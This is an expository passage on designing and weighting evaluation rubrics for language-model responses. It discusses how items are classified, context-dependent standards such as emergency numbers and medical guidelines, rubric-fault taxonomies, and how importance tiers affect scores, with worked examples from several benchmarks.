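Another common pair of labels combines how an item is checked with where it came from. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues used a language model to write rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts. They gave the model a better and a worse response to each prompt, and it identified what distinguished them and sorted the resulting items into hard rules and principles. The paper introduces hard rules as "explicit and objective constraints specified in the prompt", and principles as implicit qualities of strong responses.

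The instructions to the model, however, mention only an item's source. An item is a hard rule if the user asked for it and a principle if it comes from comparing responses. Separate instructions for the judge define an item as objective if the judge can verify it without opinion, as with a word limit or a required format, and subjective if it takes interpretation, as with "be creative" or "write clearly".

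The two definitions conflict whenever a user asks for creative or clear writing. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a description of a vivid and unique character, with strong imagery and creative language, in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric labels all of these requirements hard rules. A grader can check the length by counting paragraphs, but "Use strong imagery and creative language" is close to the judge's example of a subjective item.

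Conversely, an implicit item can be easy to check. The user comparing universities asked for the key figures to be "aligned for each school". Wang and colleagues inferred that the response should contain a table with one row per school, and labelled the item implicit and objective. The source rule would class this item as a principle, like originality, although a grader can settle it at a glance.

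All four combinations of the two labels therefore occur:

| | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Has fewer than two paragraphs | Uses strong imagery and creative language |
| Implicit | Presents the figures in a table with one row per school | Maintains a consistent tone |

The table item and its published labels come from the university comparison. The other three items come from the character description, where Liu and colleagues labelled the two explicit items hard rules and the item on tone a principle. The instructions to the judge determine whether each of these three counts as "objective" or "subjective".

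Reading "hard rule" as "easy to check" would misplace two of these four items. The mistake would be more serious for factual accuracy, because Liu and colleagues list factuality as a principle, alongside stylistic coherence, so a false date would fall into the same category as a dull sentence.

Liu and colleagues also forbid items that mention specific names, numbers or historical facts. They want each rubric to apply to any response to the prompt, rather than just describe the better of the two the model saw. But the rule excludes self-contained factual items, such as the one that names Ottawa.

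Two of the same researchers later separated an item's type from how it is checked. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a hard rule is an explicit requirement that a response must meet to be acceptable. A principle is a quality that a response can have to a greater or lesser degree. The judge scores a hard rule as 0 or 1 and a principle from 0 to 100. An item's type is "independent of how it is checked", so the judge may have to settle a hard rule by reading.

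Items also differ in how they can be checked. An item is mechanical if a program could compute the verdict from the characters of the response, as with word counts, forbidden terms, valid formats and arithmetic. The judge can write and run short programs to check these items. All other items are semantic, and the judge has to read the response and reason about it.

An example from the earlier paper shows why a hard rule may be semantic. A user asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The better response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the worse one is "I did not hear from you". The request is explicit and leaves no room for compromise, but a program that looked for the word "not" would pass both responses. Someone has to read them to see that the worse one denies the wrong thing. A principle can also be mechanical. If an item rewarded short sentences,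 a program could compute their average length and convert it to a score from 0 to 100.

In the training data that Liu and Wang produced, 56% of the items are hard rules, and the judge ran a program in 58.9% of its evaluations. These similar figures don't show that the hard rules are the mechanical items, because each evaluation covers about five items on average and counts towards the 58.9% even if the program checks only one of them.

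The definition still ties an item's importance to its source, because a hard rule has to be explicit. Read literally, it does not cover a requirement that nobody states but every acceptable response must meet, such as not recommending a fatal dose of a drug. A rubric writer who follows the definition would have to treat such a requirement as a principle or count it as part of the request.

The distinction between mechanical and semantic items matters because a language model can fail at simple counting. One of the two responses about the vivid character contained at least two paragraph breaks, so it broke the length rule. But another judging model, RRM-7B, rated both responses as within the limit and chose the longer one. The item was objective in the ordinary sense, but the model read the responses instead of counting their paragraphs. Whether an item can be checked therefore depends partly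 on the grader's method.

### Five questions for a new item

An author can work out how to settle an item by asking these questions in order:

1. Does the item leave out an answer, definition or tolerance that the author could supply? If so, the author should add it before continuing.
2. Could a program compute the verdict from the text of the response alone? If so, a program should settle it.
3. Does the item require one particular value or statement, which a response either gives or doesn't give? If so, a grader can settle it by matching, which means finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the answer in the item.
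4. Does the grader need specialist knowledge that the item doesn't contain? If so, the author should record this and ask the last question about specialists only.
5. Would two suitable graders agree on a near miss? The author can write one response that barely passes and one that barely fails, and ask two people to grade them. If they agree, careful reading settles the item. If they don't, it is a matter of judgment.

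The question about a missing answer comes first because supplying the answer can change the replies to the later questions, as adding "Ottawa" does for the item about Canada's capital. The questions don't cover whether the user asked for something or how much it matters, because other labels do.

The procedure gives different results for the following five items.

A program can check the item "Has fewer than two paragraphs" by counting, but the item's author may first need to say whether a heading or a bulleted list counts as a paragraph.

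The item **"Gives the departure time of the last train"** doesn't include the correct time, so the author changes it to "Gives the departure time of the last train as 18:15". A program that only searched for "18:15" would fail a response that gives the time as "a quarter past six in the evening", so matching the answer takes a grader or the combination of a language model and a program that Yu and colleagues use.

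**"Distinguishes how three positioning algorithms work."** This item is shortened from one by Wang and colleagues, for a researcher writing about locating objects indoors by radio. The full item names the algorithms but doesn't explain them. One response failed because it omitted one of the three, which any careful reader could have noticed. A specialist would have to grade a response that described all three in vague or slightly wrong terms. If the item's author added a sentence on how each algorithm works, a non-specialist could grade most responses by reading them.

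The item "Uses strong imagery and creative language" is a matter of judgment. Neither a program nor matching can settle it. Grading it needs no specialist, but two readers could easily disagree about a competent, slightly conventional description. The item's author could replace it with "Contains at least two metaphors", but a response with two clichéd metaphors would then pass and an original description without metaphors would fail.

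The item **"Keeps a friendly tone"** also requires judgment in close cases. Graders would agree that a warm response passes and a rude one fails, but they might disagree about a response that is polite but businesslike.

The table applies the earlier definitions to the same items, with the answer included in the train item. Liu and colleagues classed the length and imagery items as hard rules, and the other labels are inferred from the definitions.

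| Item | By subject matter | By expected agreement | By extraction and matching | By expertise | By hard rule or principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two paragraphs | Objective | Objective | Probably fuzzy | Formal | Hard rule |
| Last train at 18:15 | Objective | Objective | Verifiable | Formal | Not allowed |
| Three algorithms | Objective | Objective for specialists | Fuzzy | Expert | Not allowed |
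| Strong imagery | Subjective | Not objective | Fuzzy | Academic | Hard rule |
| Friendly tone | Subjective | Objective for most responses | Fuzzy | Academic | Principle |

The paragraph limit is probably "fuzzy" under the extraction rule only because the programs that Yu and colleagues describe compare stated values, and the response doesn't state how many paragraphs it has. Liu and Wang would call the same item mechanical. Someone who took "fuzzy" to mean "open to opinion" would distrust the verdict on one of the easiest items in the rubric to check.

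The items about trains and algorithms are "not allowed" in the last column because they contain specific facts or names. Liu and colleagues could keep a general version of the train item, such as "States the departure time", as a hard rule, but then a response that gave the wrong time would pass unless the judge knew the timetable.

The item on imagery is a hard rule, but it is subjective and fuzzy. If a developer reported how often a model obeys hard rules, the score would combine paragraph counts with opinions about prose. A change in the judge's taste could then look like a change in the model's ability to follow instructions.

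The friendly tone is a subjective topic, but graders may agree on it more often than on the three algorithms, because most models write politely most of the time. A reader who saw only the label "subjective" would expect less agreement. A later reader would learn more if the author recorded "general reader, judgment in close cases" for the tone and "specialist, reading" for the algorithms, instead of a single word for each.

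## Handling items that look factual but depend on context

Some rubric items look factual but are context-dependent, meaning that the right standard changes with the time, the place, the reader, the purpose of the answer or the conventions of a profession. For example, a grader can settle "Tells the user to call 119 for an ambulance" by finding the number in the response, and most of the definitions in use would class the item as objective. Yet 119 is the right number in Japan but not in Canada. Such items are easy to miss because graders can agree on every verdict and still fail answers that are correct for the person who asked.

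### What the right standard can depend on

The table gives one item for each source of dependence. The price comes from Wang and colleagues. The item about asking for more information comes from a rubric by Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. The bicarbonate dose comes from the medical rubric that Gunjal and colleagues published. The others are based on HealthBench items that Hisada and colleagues revised for Japan.

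| Depends on | Item | Why the standard varies |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Tells a user with chest pain to call 191, 192 or 193 | These are Brazilian numbers |
| Date | States that Plan A costs $20 a month | The company may change its price |
| Reader | Suggests caffeine for drowsiness | The user may be breastfeeding |
| Purpose | Ends by asking for more information (pitfall) | A vague complaint calls for questions, and a simple query doesn't |
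| Professional convention | Uses the American Heart Association's blood-pressure stages | Japanese doctors have their own society's stages |
| Reference answer | Recommends about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate | Another expert's answer might give a different dose |

Hisada and colleagues measured the effect of location by grading the same responses with two versions of each rubric, one machine-translated and one adapted to Japan. In one conversation translated from Brazilian Portuguese, a user describes acute chest pain. The translated rubric still gave 9 points for including the Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 responses from 18 models did so. When the item listed Japan's ambulance number, 119, instead, 48 responses passed. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but left out the number. One response by Claude Opus 5.5 scored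 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the adapted one because four of its 25 verdicts changed.

Medical items also go out of date. The Japanese rubrics draw on the country's 2025 guidelines for high blood pressure and its HPV vaccination policy for the 2026 fiscal year, so they will need updating. An answer can also be too recent for its item. Wang and colleagues found that research agents, particularly Hy4 Preview, sometimes reported current figures when the user had set an earlier cutoff, so the figures could be accurate on the day of the search but wrong for the task.

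The caffeine item comes from the rubric for answering a breastfeeding woman who asked how to feel less groggy on sertraline. The original rubric awarded 5 points for suggesting caffeine for drowsiness and deducted 9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding. The award would suit many drowsy adults, but the deduction applies because this user had said she was breastfeeding.

Anyone can check whether a response ends with a question, but the purpose of the answer determines whether it should. Abdoli and colleagues deduct 2 points for ending with a question in a rubric about the names of banknotes. HealthBench rewards clarifying questions when a user has left out something a clinician would need. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, nobody was there to reply, so an agent that asked a question could end its run without writing a report.

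Professional conventions can look like universal facts. American and Japanese medical societies divide blood-pressure readings into stages differently, so the same reading can be assigned different stages. For patients who have to pause the blood thinner warfarin, the Japanese version of one item replaces enoxaparin, a low-molecular-weight heparin, with unfractionated heparin. These items are not matters of taste, but each is correct only within one country's medical practice.

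A rubric's standards seem to apply less well in another country than its topics do. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge which parts of HealthBench would work in Japan. The model classed 82% of the 5,000 conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of their rubrics. No physician checked these classifications, so the exact shares are uncertain. In the later study, physicians reviewed 79 conversations and gave reasons for revising 54 of them. Their reasons concerned guidelines in 19 conversations, drugs and devices in 15, care pathways in 14, language in 11 and emergency contacts in 10.

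It is hard to tell in advance which rubrics need this work. Two physicians sorted 80 rubrics into those usable as translated, those needing minor edits and those needing major ones, and they agreed on only 43. A language model agreed with the first physician on 33 of 79. Hisada and colleagues therefore had specialists review every rubric in full. An author adding a "depends on context" label to each item would probably face the same difficulty.

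When the judge graded the same responses with both versions of the rubrics, it changed its verdict on 25.5% of the items adapted to Japan, but only 7.3% of the items whose wording stayed the same. The models' average score on these conversations rose by only 0.018 because many of the changes cancelled out, so a developer who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that translation was good enough.

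### How authors repair these items

Authors can make such an item safe to grade in several ways, most of which move a judgment from the grader to the author. This makes verdicts more consistent, but the author's mistakes then affect every response.

The simplest fix is to write the expected answer into the item, as with Ottawa and the price of Plan A. The author then takes over the research and decides which country's or which year's answer counts.

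An error in the embedded answer can make an item hard for a grader to interpret. One HealthBench item awarded 10 points to a response that "incorrectly states that the herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines". The statement is correct, so a grader could not tell whether the item rewarded the truth or a mistake. Reviewers changed "incorrectly" to "correctly".

Swapping one answer for another can also make an item wrong. Hisada and colleagues describe a pitfall item about a cough syrup from an Italian conversation. If an author replaced only the drug's name with a Japanese product, the item would penalize an accurate statement about that product's ingredients, because the two syrups have different formulas. A local name can also make a faulty item look repaired. Five items kept foreign assumptions until the final review, and each contained a Japanese term that hid the problem. In one, the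 term was an institution's name, but the service the item described does not exist in Japan.

Adding a date and a unit narrows the embedded answer. The price item, for example, specifies US dollars and 30 June 2026, so it is still true for June if the price rises to $22 in August. But graders could disagree about a response that says "$20 a month" without a date. A response that gives the August price, correctly dated, would fail, although it is more useful to someone about to subscribe. The author has to decide whether the user wants the June price or the current one, and the prompt should make this clear.

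When a request is approximate, the rubric author can set a tolerance once so that each grader doesn't have to choose the limits. For a request of about 100 words, Wang and colleagues suggest accepting 80 to 120. A program can then check the result. The drawback is that an answer of 120 words passes and one of 121 fails, though no reader would notice the difference.

Adding a number can also reconcile items that seem to conflict. In the breastfeeding woman's rubric, a reviewer limited the penalty to caffeine "beyond an appropriate range", and another physician supplied the range: about 200 to 300 milligrams a day, or two to three cups, which has little effect on breast milk. A response can now suggest a cup of coffee without losing points, and the grader can apply the item without knowing about caffeine.

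If an item has several right answers, the rubric's author can list them. Abdoli and colleagues replace "Names a Nobel Prize winner in Physics in 2023" with an item that names Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier and accepts any of them. This works well because they were the only winners that year.

A HealthBench item for a user newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes requires advice to eat more protein to feel full, with examples that include tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. GPT-4.1, answering in Japanese, recommended lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The judge in the 2025 study by Hisada and colleagues failed the response, partly because it did not mention the listed foods. The judge also objected, more fairly, that the response never advised eating more protein to feel full, so the food list may not have decided the verdict.

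HealthBench's instruction to the judge that a response doesn't have to include every example when an item says "such as", "for example" or "including" is meant to prevent this mistake. The judge must still decide how many examples are enough and whether a food that isn't on the list counts. The item's writer could settle both questions by writing "names at least two foods rich in protein, such as fish or yogurt; other protein-rich foods count".

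Lists of alternatives also raise a question about partial credit. Many items in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark of 525 conversations with clinicians, require "at least one of the following". In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split each of these into separate items that shared the original points, then graded the same responses again. In 52 of the 219 cases they could examine, the response met exactly one alternative, so it earned full credit before the split and only a fraction afterwards.

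Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing such requirements as separate items, though they accept that the author may have meant "at least one of". That is clearly the meaning in the Nobel example, where the user asked for only one winner. Splitting that item would give a response that names one winner only a third of the points.

For open-ended recommendations, Wang and colleagues also make items that require a particular example optional unless the user asked for that example, and they use a separate item to test whether the response compares the options properly. The rubric writer decides what is essential and what is only one way to meet the need. This reduces the penalty for a valid answer that uses a different example but doesn't remove it, because the optional item still counts towards the total weight. Suppose a travel rubric has two required items, weighted 1.0 and 0.8, and an optional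 item, weighted 0.2, for recommending one particular museum. A response that recommends an equally good museum instead can score at most 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.90.

An author can also make an item conditional on the user's situation, for example "gives 119 if the user is in Japan, or 192 if the user is in Brazil". This helps when the user hasn't said where they are, or when one item has to serve many prompts. Often it is unnecessary, because the author knows the user's location from the conversation. The author chooses which facts about the user matter, and the grader only has to check whether the condition holds.

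If the user is in neither country, the item's condition doesn't hold, so a response that gives no number satisfies the item as written and still earns the points. If the location is unknown, the item's author could require the response to ask for it or to give the number for each likely country.

An author who adds a condition to an item also needs to know the rules in every place the condition covers. In the 2025 study, the classifying model flagged an item about clobetasol, a strong steroid for psoriasis, as inappropriate for Japan, where the drug requires a prescription. The item checks whether the response distinguishes short-term unsupervised use from longer use under a doctor. A condition about local rules might fix the item, but only if the author knew how each country regulates clobetasol.

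Hisada and colleagues told the model that drafted their revisions not to broaden an item just to make it hold everywhere. Their example of what to avoid is changing "calls 119" to "calls 119, visits an emergency department, or consults a provider". The broader item is valid in more places, but a response that tells someone with chest pain to make an appointment would also meet it.

All of these repairs depend on someone noticing what is missing. If nobody does, the judge can return "cannot assess", the third verdict in the software by Rao and Callison-Burch. The user of the software chooses whether to skip such an item, count it as zero, give it partial credit or treat it as a failure.

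The way an unassessable item is scored can change the total considerably. Suppose a judge finds that a response names Ottawa (weight 5) and is friendly (weight 1), but cannot assess the item about the winter coat (weight 3). Skipping the coat item gives 6/6, or 1. Counting it as zero gives 6/9, or 0.67, and giving half credit gives 7.5/9, or 0.83. Rao and Callison-Burch generally skipped such items in their own tests. Skipping avoids penalizing a response for a badly written item, but it can also reward a response for being too vague to check.

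Abstaining works only if the judge recognizes that it lacks information. A judge that wrongly assumes the user is in Brazil would mark "call 119" as not met. If a judge repeatedly abstains on an item, the author has good reason to rewrite it.

### Missing facts and vague words

Supplying a missing fact helps with ungrounded items, such as "Totals are correct" for a task with 30 invoices, but not with subjective ones, such as the item about a "clear and sufficiently detailed" summary. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of the ways rubrics fail, therefore separates the two.

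Under this definition, an item is subjective if it relies on words such as "clear", "appropriate" or "engaging" without tying them to anything a grader can observe. An item with a checklist, a threshold, a decision rule or examples of what does and doesn't qualify would not count as subjective, even if its wording still leaves some room for opinion.

For ungrounded items, which lack something the author could have supplied, Qi and colleagues distinguish three cases:

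- The task has a definite answer, but the item doesn't give the answer or say which variants and tolerances are acceptable, as with the invoice totals.
- The item demands an open-ended check without limits, such as "restaurants are open right now". It doesn't say which restaurants to check, which sources to trust or what to do if they conflict.
- The item relies on a measurement without a standard. "Exactly 20 pages", for example, depends on the font, the margins and the page size.

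A third category, "misaligned or rigid", matters just as much for context-dependent items. It covers items that grade the wrong thing, require more than the prompt does, or assume a jurisdiction, audience or tool that isn't in the prompt. For example, the item "Gives the emergency number" is ungrounded. Adding 119 makes it easier to grade, but if the user could be anywhere, it also makes the item rigid and more likely to fail a good answer.

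Qi and colleagues built the taxonomy with grounded theory, a research method that derives categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five sources, two written by people and three generated by language models, and produced 255 annotations. In the first of four rounds, they wrote free-form criticisms of each rubric, and GPT-5.2 proposed initial categories from these. The experts revised the categories, applied them to the next batch of rubrics, noted any faults that did not fit, and revised again. They stopped when new rubrics no longer produced new categories, and ended up with eight.

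The experts then tested how consistently they could apply the categories. On average, pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of the labels, with a mean kappa of 0.64. Kappa was 0.73 for "ungrounded", 0.59 for "subjective" and 0.57 for "misaligned or rigid".

The annotators' raw agreement was 86.7% for both "ungrounded" and "subjective", so these figures do not show that missing facts are easier to spot than vague words. Kappa was lower for "subjective" because the annotators gave that label to most rubrics. Raw agreement was lower for "misaligned or rigid", at 80.0%, because the experts differed over how strict is too strict. The annotators also labelled whole rubrics, so they could agree that a rubric was ungrounded while having different items in mind.

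Rubrics by people and by language models tended to fail in different ways:

| Fault | Written by people | Generated by models |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Ungrounded | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2% | 20.0% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, so one rubric can shift a figure by several points. The difference in rigidity is still large, as one would expect if experts write specific answers that hold in the setting they know.

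Language models are much less reliable at finding "ungrounded" faults than "subjective" ones, because they can see vague words in the text but have to notice that an answer is missing. When Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the taxonomy and a separate set of 50 rubrics, its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was 0.86 for "subjective" and 0.44 for "ungrounded".

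Dixit and Hosseini applied the same taxonomy to each of the 1,135 items in HealthBench Professional, using five language models as detectors. GPT-5.4 flagged 41% of the items as subjective and 23% as ungrounded. A majority of the five models flagged only 16% as subjective, but nearly as many as GPT-5.4 did as ungrounded (21%). The majority also flagged 56% as misaligned or rigid. The detectors often flagged different items, and the average kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault. Models agreed far more when they applied the benchmark's items to grade responses, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.88, than when they judged whether the items were good.

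### A rubric about Iraqi banknotes

A rubric by Abdoli and colleagues shows how far an author can make local knowledge checkable. The prompt is a question about the colloquial Iraqi names for the 25,000-dinar and 10,000-dinar banknotes. According to the expert's answer, the names come from the notes' colours, red and green. A native speaker used that answer to write five positive items before seeing any response to be graded. After reading a response by Meta's model Muse Spark, the expert added six pitfall items for the errors in it. The weights and quality axes below are as published, and the last column is inferred from the wording.

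| Item | Weight | Quality axis | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the "red" name for the 25,000 note | 10 | Accuracy | Matching |
| Gives the "green" name for the 10,000 note | 10 | Accuracy | Matching |
| Explains that the names come from the colours | 8 | Accuracy | Reading |
| Stays focused on the two notes | 5 | Completeness | Reading |
| Uses authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing | 4 | Communication quality | A native speaker |
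| Gives the word for 250 dinars as the name of the 25,000 note | −6 | Accuracy | Matching |
| Gives the term for 1,000 US dollars as a name for 10,000 dinars | −5 | Accuracy | Matching |
| Gives the word for 100 US dollars as meaning 100,000 dinars | −5 | Accuracy | Matching |
| Gives an invented name for 50,000 dinars | −4 | Accuracy | Matching |
| Says the names arose from inflation after 2003 | −4 | Accuracy | Reading |
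| Ends by asking for more information | −2 | Communication quality | Reading |

The original items include the Arabic words, so anyone who can read Arabic script can check the names without knowing Iraqi slang. Without the Arabic words, an outsider could easily have accepted Muse Spark's wrong answers, several of which were real slang terms for other sums of money. Muse Spark failed all five positive items and made all six errors, for a total of −26 out of a possible 37.

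The item about authentic dialect can't be handled this way. Abdoli and colleagues tell authors to put all the knowledge a grader needs into the item, but one sentence can't capture a native speaker's sense of what sounds natural. Requiring a few typical Iraqi words would work no better than counting metaphors, because a stilted response could pass and a natural one could fail. Native speakers from different parts of Iraq might also disagree about a phrase. It makes sense to keep the item as it is, note that it requires a native speaker, and give it a low weight, as the author did. In the study, language models had the most trouble grading this kind of implicit cultural knowledge.

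"Stays focused on the two notes" has a different problem. A grader can check it fairly easily by looking for discussion of other banknotes, but the item is assigned to the completeness quality axis, even though a response fails it by including too much. The expert recorded the failure as an "irrelevant addition". Instruction following or communication quality would be a better axis. Under the current label, a model could lose completeness points for giving extra information, and a developer who responded by training it to write more would make the problem worse.

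The rubric also penalizes some mistakes twice, which the guidelines forbid. Muse Spark missed 10 points for not giving the "red" name and lost another 6 for giving a wrong name instead. It also missed the item on staying focused because of its remarks on the 50,000 and 100,000 sums, and received two separate penalties for the same remarks. All of these items are easy to check, so testing whether graders agree would not reveal the overlap.

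Listing the names in the rubric also doesn't show that they are the only correct ones. Only one expert graded each response in the data set, so the study could not measure whether a second native speaker would have accepted another name. Slang may vary with age or region, and a new banknote design could make the colours outdated.

### When experts dispute the embedded answer

Banknote slang is a fairly harmless case, but in medicine or law a critic can object that writing one expert's answer into an item hides a real dispute. Readers may then mistake graders' agreement about a response for experts' agreement about the answer.

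The sertraline rubric shows how merging items can hide a dispute. HealthBench had combined items from several physicians, and some of them conflicted. One item awarded 7 points for suggesting that the woman could split or skip a dose when fatigue builds up. Another deducted 10 for recommending such changes without sending her to her psychiatrist first, so the same advice could trigger both. A third deducted 8 for claiming that changes to the schedule always require seeing a healthcare provider.

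When Hisada and colleagues revised the rubric, a reviewer pointed out that stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse. The team changed the 7-point reward for advising this into a 10-point penalty. The new rubric is consistent and probably safer, but a reader who sees only the final version can't tell that the original rewarded this advice.

One reply is that if an item leaves the answer out, the judge has to settle the dispute itself. With an item like "gives appropriate advice about changing the dose", the judge might settle it differently for each response, and nobody could see which answer it had used. If the item includes the answer, a critic can find it and challenge it. This is a strong argument for writing the answer down, though it doesn't show that the answer is right.

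Rubric writers can also base items on published evidence instead of personal opinion. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its physicians wrote and weighted items without a stated link to medical evidence. The GAPS system generates items from authoritative guidelines, using GRADE, a standard method for rating the strength of medical evidence. This gives each item a source that a reader can check. Some disputes remain because guidelines differ between countries and change over time, as those on blood pressure do.

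Open conflict with the guidelines may be fairly rare. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the items in HealthBench Professional with the relevant guidelines, using a language model and manual checks. After setting aside 150 items that were not about clinical matters, it sorted the remaining 985 as follows:

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the item | 881 |
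| The guideline does not cover the item | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts the item | 28 |
| The guideline reports a lack of consensus or evidence | 9 |

About 89% of the clinical items therefore had support, or 86% after allowing for classification errors. This weakens the objection for most items, but a passage in one guideline doesn't prove that experts agree, because another guideline may recommend something else.

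Dixit and Hosseini examined these same items, and a majority of their detectors flagged 56% of them as misaligned or rigid. Both results can be true, because a guideline may support giving a certain drug while the user's question leaves room for a good answer that never mentions it.

Better records would address much of the objection. Hisada and colleagues published the earlier versions of each item with the physicians' reasons for changing it, so another team can reopen a decision or update it when a guideline changes. Few graders will read this history, and they don't need it to apply the item, but it matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the standard.

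If the dispute is unresolved, the rubric's author can write it into the item. For one of the nine items on which the guideline reports no consensus, the rubric might require the response to say that the evidence is unsettled and describe the main options. A response that confidently recommends one option would then fail. A grader could check this easily, but the rubric's author would have to be right that the question is still open, and a new trial could settle it.

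## Setting importance tiers and seeing what they do to a score

Some definitions of importance tiers refer to fact and style as well as importance, so a tier may partly reflect how easily a grader can check an item. A tier's effect on the score depends on the rule for combining items. A response can lose a fifth of its points for a wrong answer under one rule and all of them for the same answer under another.

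### The main tier schemes

Gunjal and colleagues have the language model that writes their rubrics assign each item a tier and a number. Essential items, which a response must meet to be valid, get 5. Important items, which strongly affect quality, get 3 or 4. Optional items, which are nice to have, get 1 or 2, and pitfalls get −1 or −2.

For training with a weighted sum, the researchers replaced these numbers with one weight per tier: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. They say their pitfalls are phrased positively, for example "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the error. A pitfall counts for at most two fifths as much as an essential item in the written rubric, but nine tenths as much in training.

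In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 items for 101 research tasks and divide them into mandatory and optional ones. Mandatory items have a weight of 4 or 5, or −4 or −5 if they describe an error that makes the response harmful or invalidates its reasoning. Optional items have weights from −3 to 3.

*PRBench* sorts items into six bands of importance. Critically important items have weights from 8 to 10, important ones from 4 to 7, and slightly important ones from 1 to 3, and three matching bands cover errors. Experts choose the band first and then a number within it, which should make their weights more consistent. The tutoring items by Srinivasa and colleagues can only have weights of 5, 1 or −5.

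One way to compare these schemes is to count how many of the least important items make up for one of the most important.

| Source | Top tier | Lowest positive tier | Low-tier items that equal one top-tier item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, in training | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 4 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 1.3 to 5 |
| *PRBench* | 8 to 10 | 1 to 3 | 2.7 to 10 |
| Srinivasa and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 5 |

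Other rubrics give each item a tier and a separate weight. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, experts label each item essential, important or optional and also give it a weight from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues also keep their "must have" label separate from the weight. This lets rubric writers make finer distinctions, but a "must have" item can then have a low weight, and a reader who sees only the label will overestimate its effect on the score.

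A total score doesn't show which tier the lost points came from. Suppose a rubric has two mandatory items worth 5 each and four optional ones worth 3, 3, 2 and 2. A response that meets both mandatory items and one optional item worth 2 scores 12/20, or 0.60. A response that misses only one mandatory item and one optional item worth 3 also scores 0.60. Sharma and colleagues likewise note that a score of 60% could mean a dangerous gap or just a lack of polish. Reporting the share of mandatory items met alongside the total would distinguish these cases.

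### Fact and style inside the tiers

Gunjal and colleagues' instructions tie an item's importance to its subject matter. Essential items are for "critical facts or safety checks", important ones for key reasoning, completeness or clarity, and optional ones for "helpful style or extra depth". A model that follows these instructions will put many items that name a fact in the top tier and most items about style in the bottom one, whatever the user needs.

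Other schemes have a milder form of the same link. *PRBench* uses its lowest positive band for details that improve clarity or precision without affecting the core of the answer. Sharma and colleagues mention stylistic weaknesses only under the weight −1. Wang and colleagues' rule that unavoidable subjective items should be optional has a similar effect.

In such data sets, higher agreement on essential items may only mean that graders agree more about facts than about style. To test whether importance itself affects agreement, a researcher would have to compare similar items in different tiers, such as named facts that are essential in one rubric and optional in another.

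The link is far from perfect, even in rubrics that follow the instructions. The examples of optional items that Gunjal and colleagues give the model include stating "The final answer is (B)", which a program could check, and remaining concise, which takes judgment. "Extra depth" can also be factual, and the "key reasoning" in the middle tier may be harder to check than either.

Yu and colleagues divide items into essential and additional ones, but not by separating fact from style. Their additional items cover further facts about the image, background knowledge and intermediate steps, and their instructions rule out subjective items in both tiers. If graders agreed less on the additional items, differences in taste would probably not be the reason.

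Tying importance to facts causes the most trouble when the user cares mainly about style. Someone who asks for help with a letter of condolence may need a gentle tone more than any fact, but a rubric author who applied the definitions literally would make the tone optional, worth 0.3. A better test is whether a response that failed only that item would still be acceptable. The author can apply this test without considering how a grader would check the item.

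### The sodium bicarbonate rubric

The rubric for the man with dangerously acidic blood shows that an item's importance tier may not match how easy the item is to check. Its reference dose is about 150 milliequivalents (mEq), not the full 780. The table lists all seven items published by Gunjal and colleagues, from easiest to hardest to check. The order is estimated from the items' wording, since nobody has measured agreement on them.

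| The response... | Tier | Training weight | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Finds the dose and decides whether it is close enough |
| Uses the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 1.0 | Finds the formula |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 before adjusting the dose | Important | 0.7 | Finds the calculation and checks the order |
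| Mentions that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis and calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | Reads for two linked points |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids the complications of correcting too fast | Important | 0.7 | Reads for an explanation |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately in the explanation | Important | 0.7 | Looks up the blood values in the prompt and decides what counts as using them |
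| "Does not mention" the risks of rapid overcorrection, if it gives only the full dose | Pitfall | 0.9 | Untangles a negative and a condition |

The two essential items are among the easiest to check, as you would expect from the instructions. But the optional item is easier to check than two of the important ones, and the pitfall is probably the hardest.

The pitfall's wording makes it hard to grade. A response satisfies the literal wording by leaving out the warning, so a judge that applied it with the training weight of 0.9 would reward the omission that the item is meant to discourage. It is also unclear how to grade a response that recommends 150 mEq, because the condition about the full dose doesn't apply.

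The seven training weights add up to 5.3. Suppose a response shows the calculation, explains the need for a partial correction and recommends 390 mEq, half the full amount. If it fails only the dose item, it scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

Suppose another response recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows neither the formula nor the calculation. It loses 1.0 and 0.7 and scores 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. The user asked how much bicarbonate to give, so anyone who accepts the reference answer would prefer this response. It still ranks lower because two items reward nearly the same calculation and together count for more than the dose. The rubric's original numbers give the same ranking, with 14/22 for this response and 17/22 for the other.

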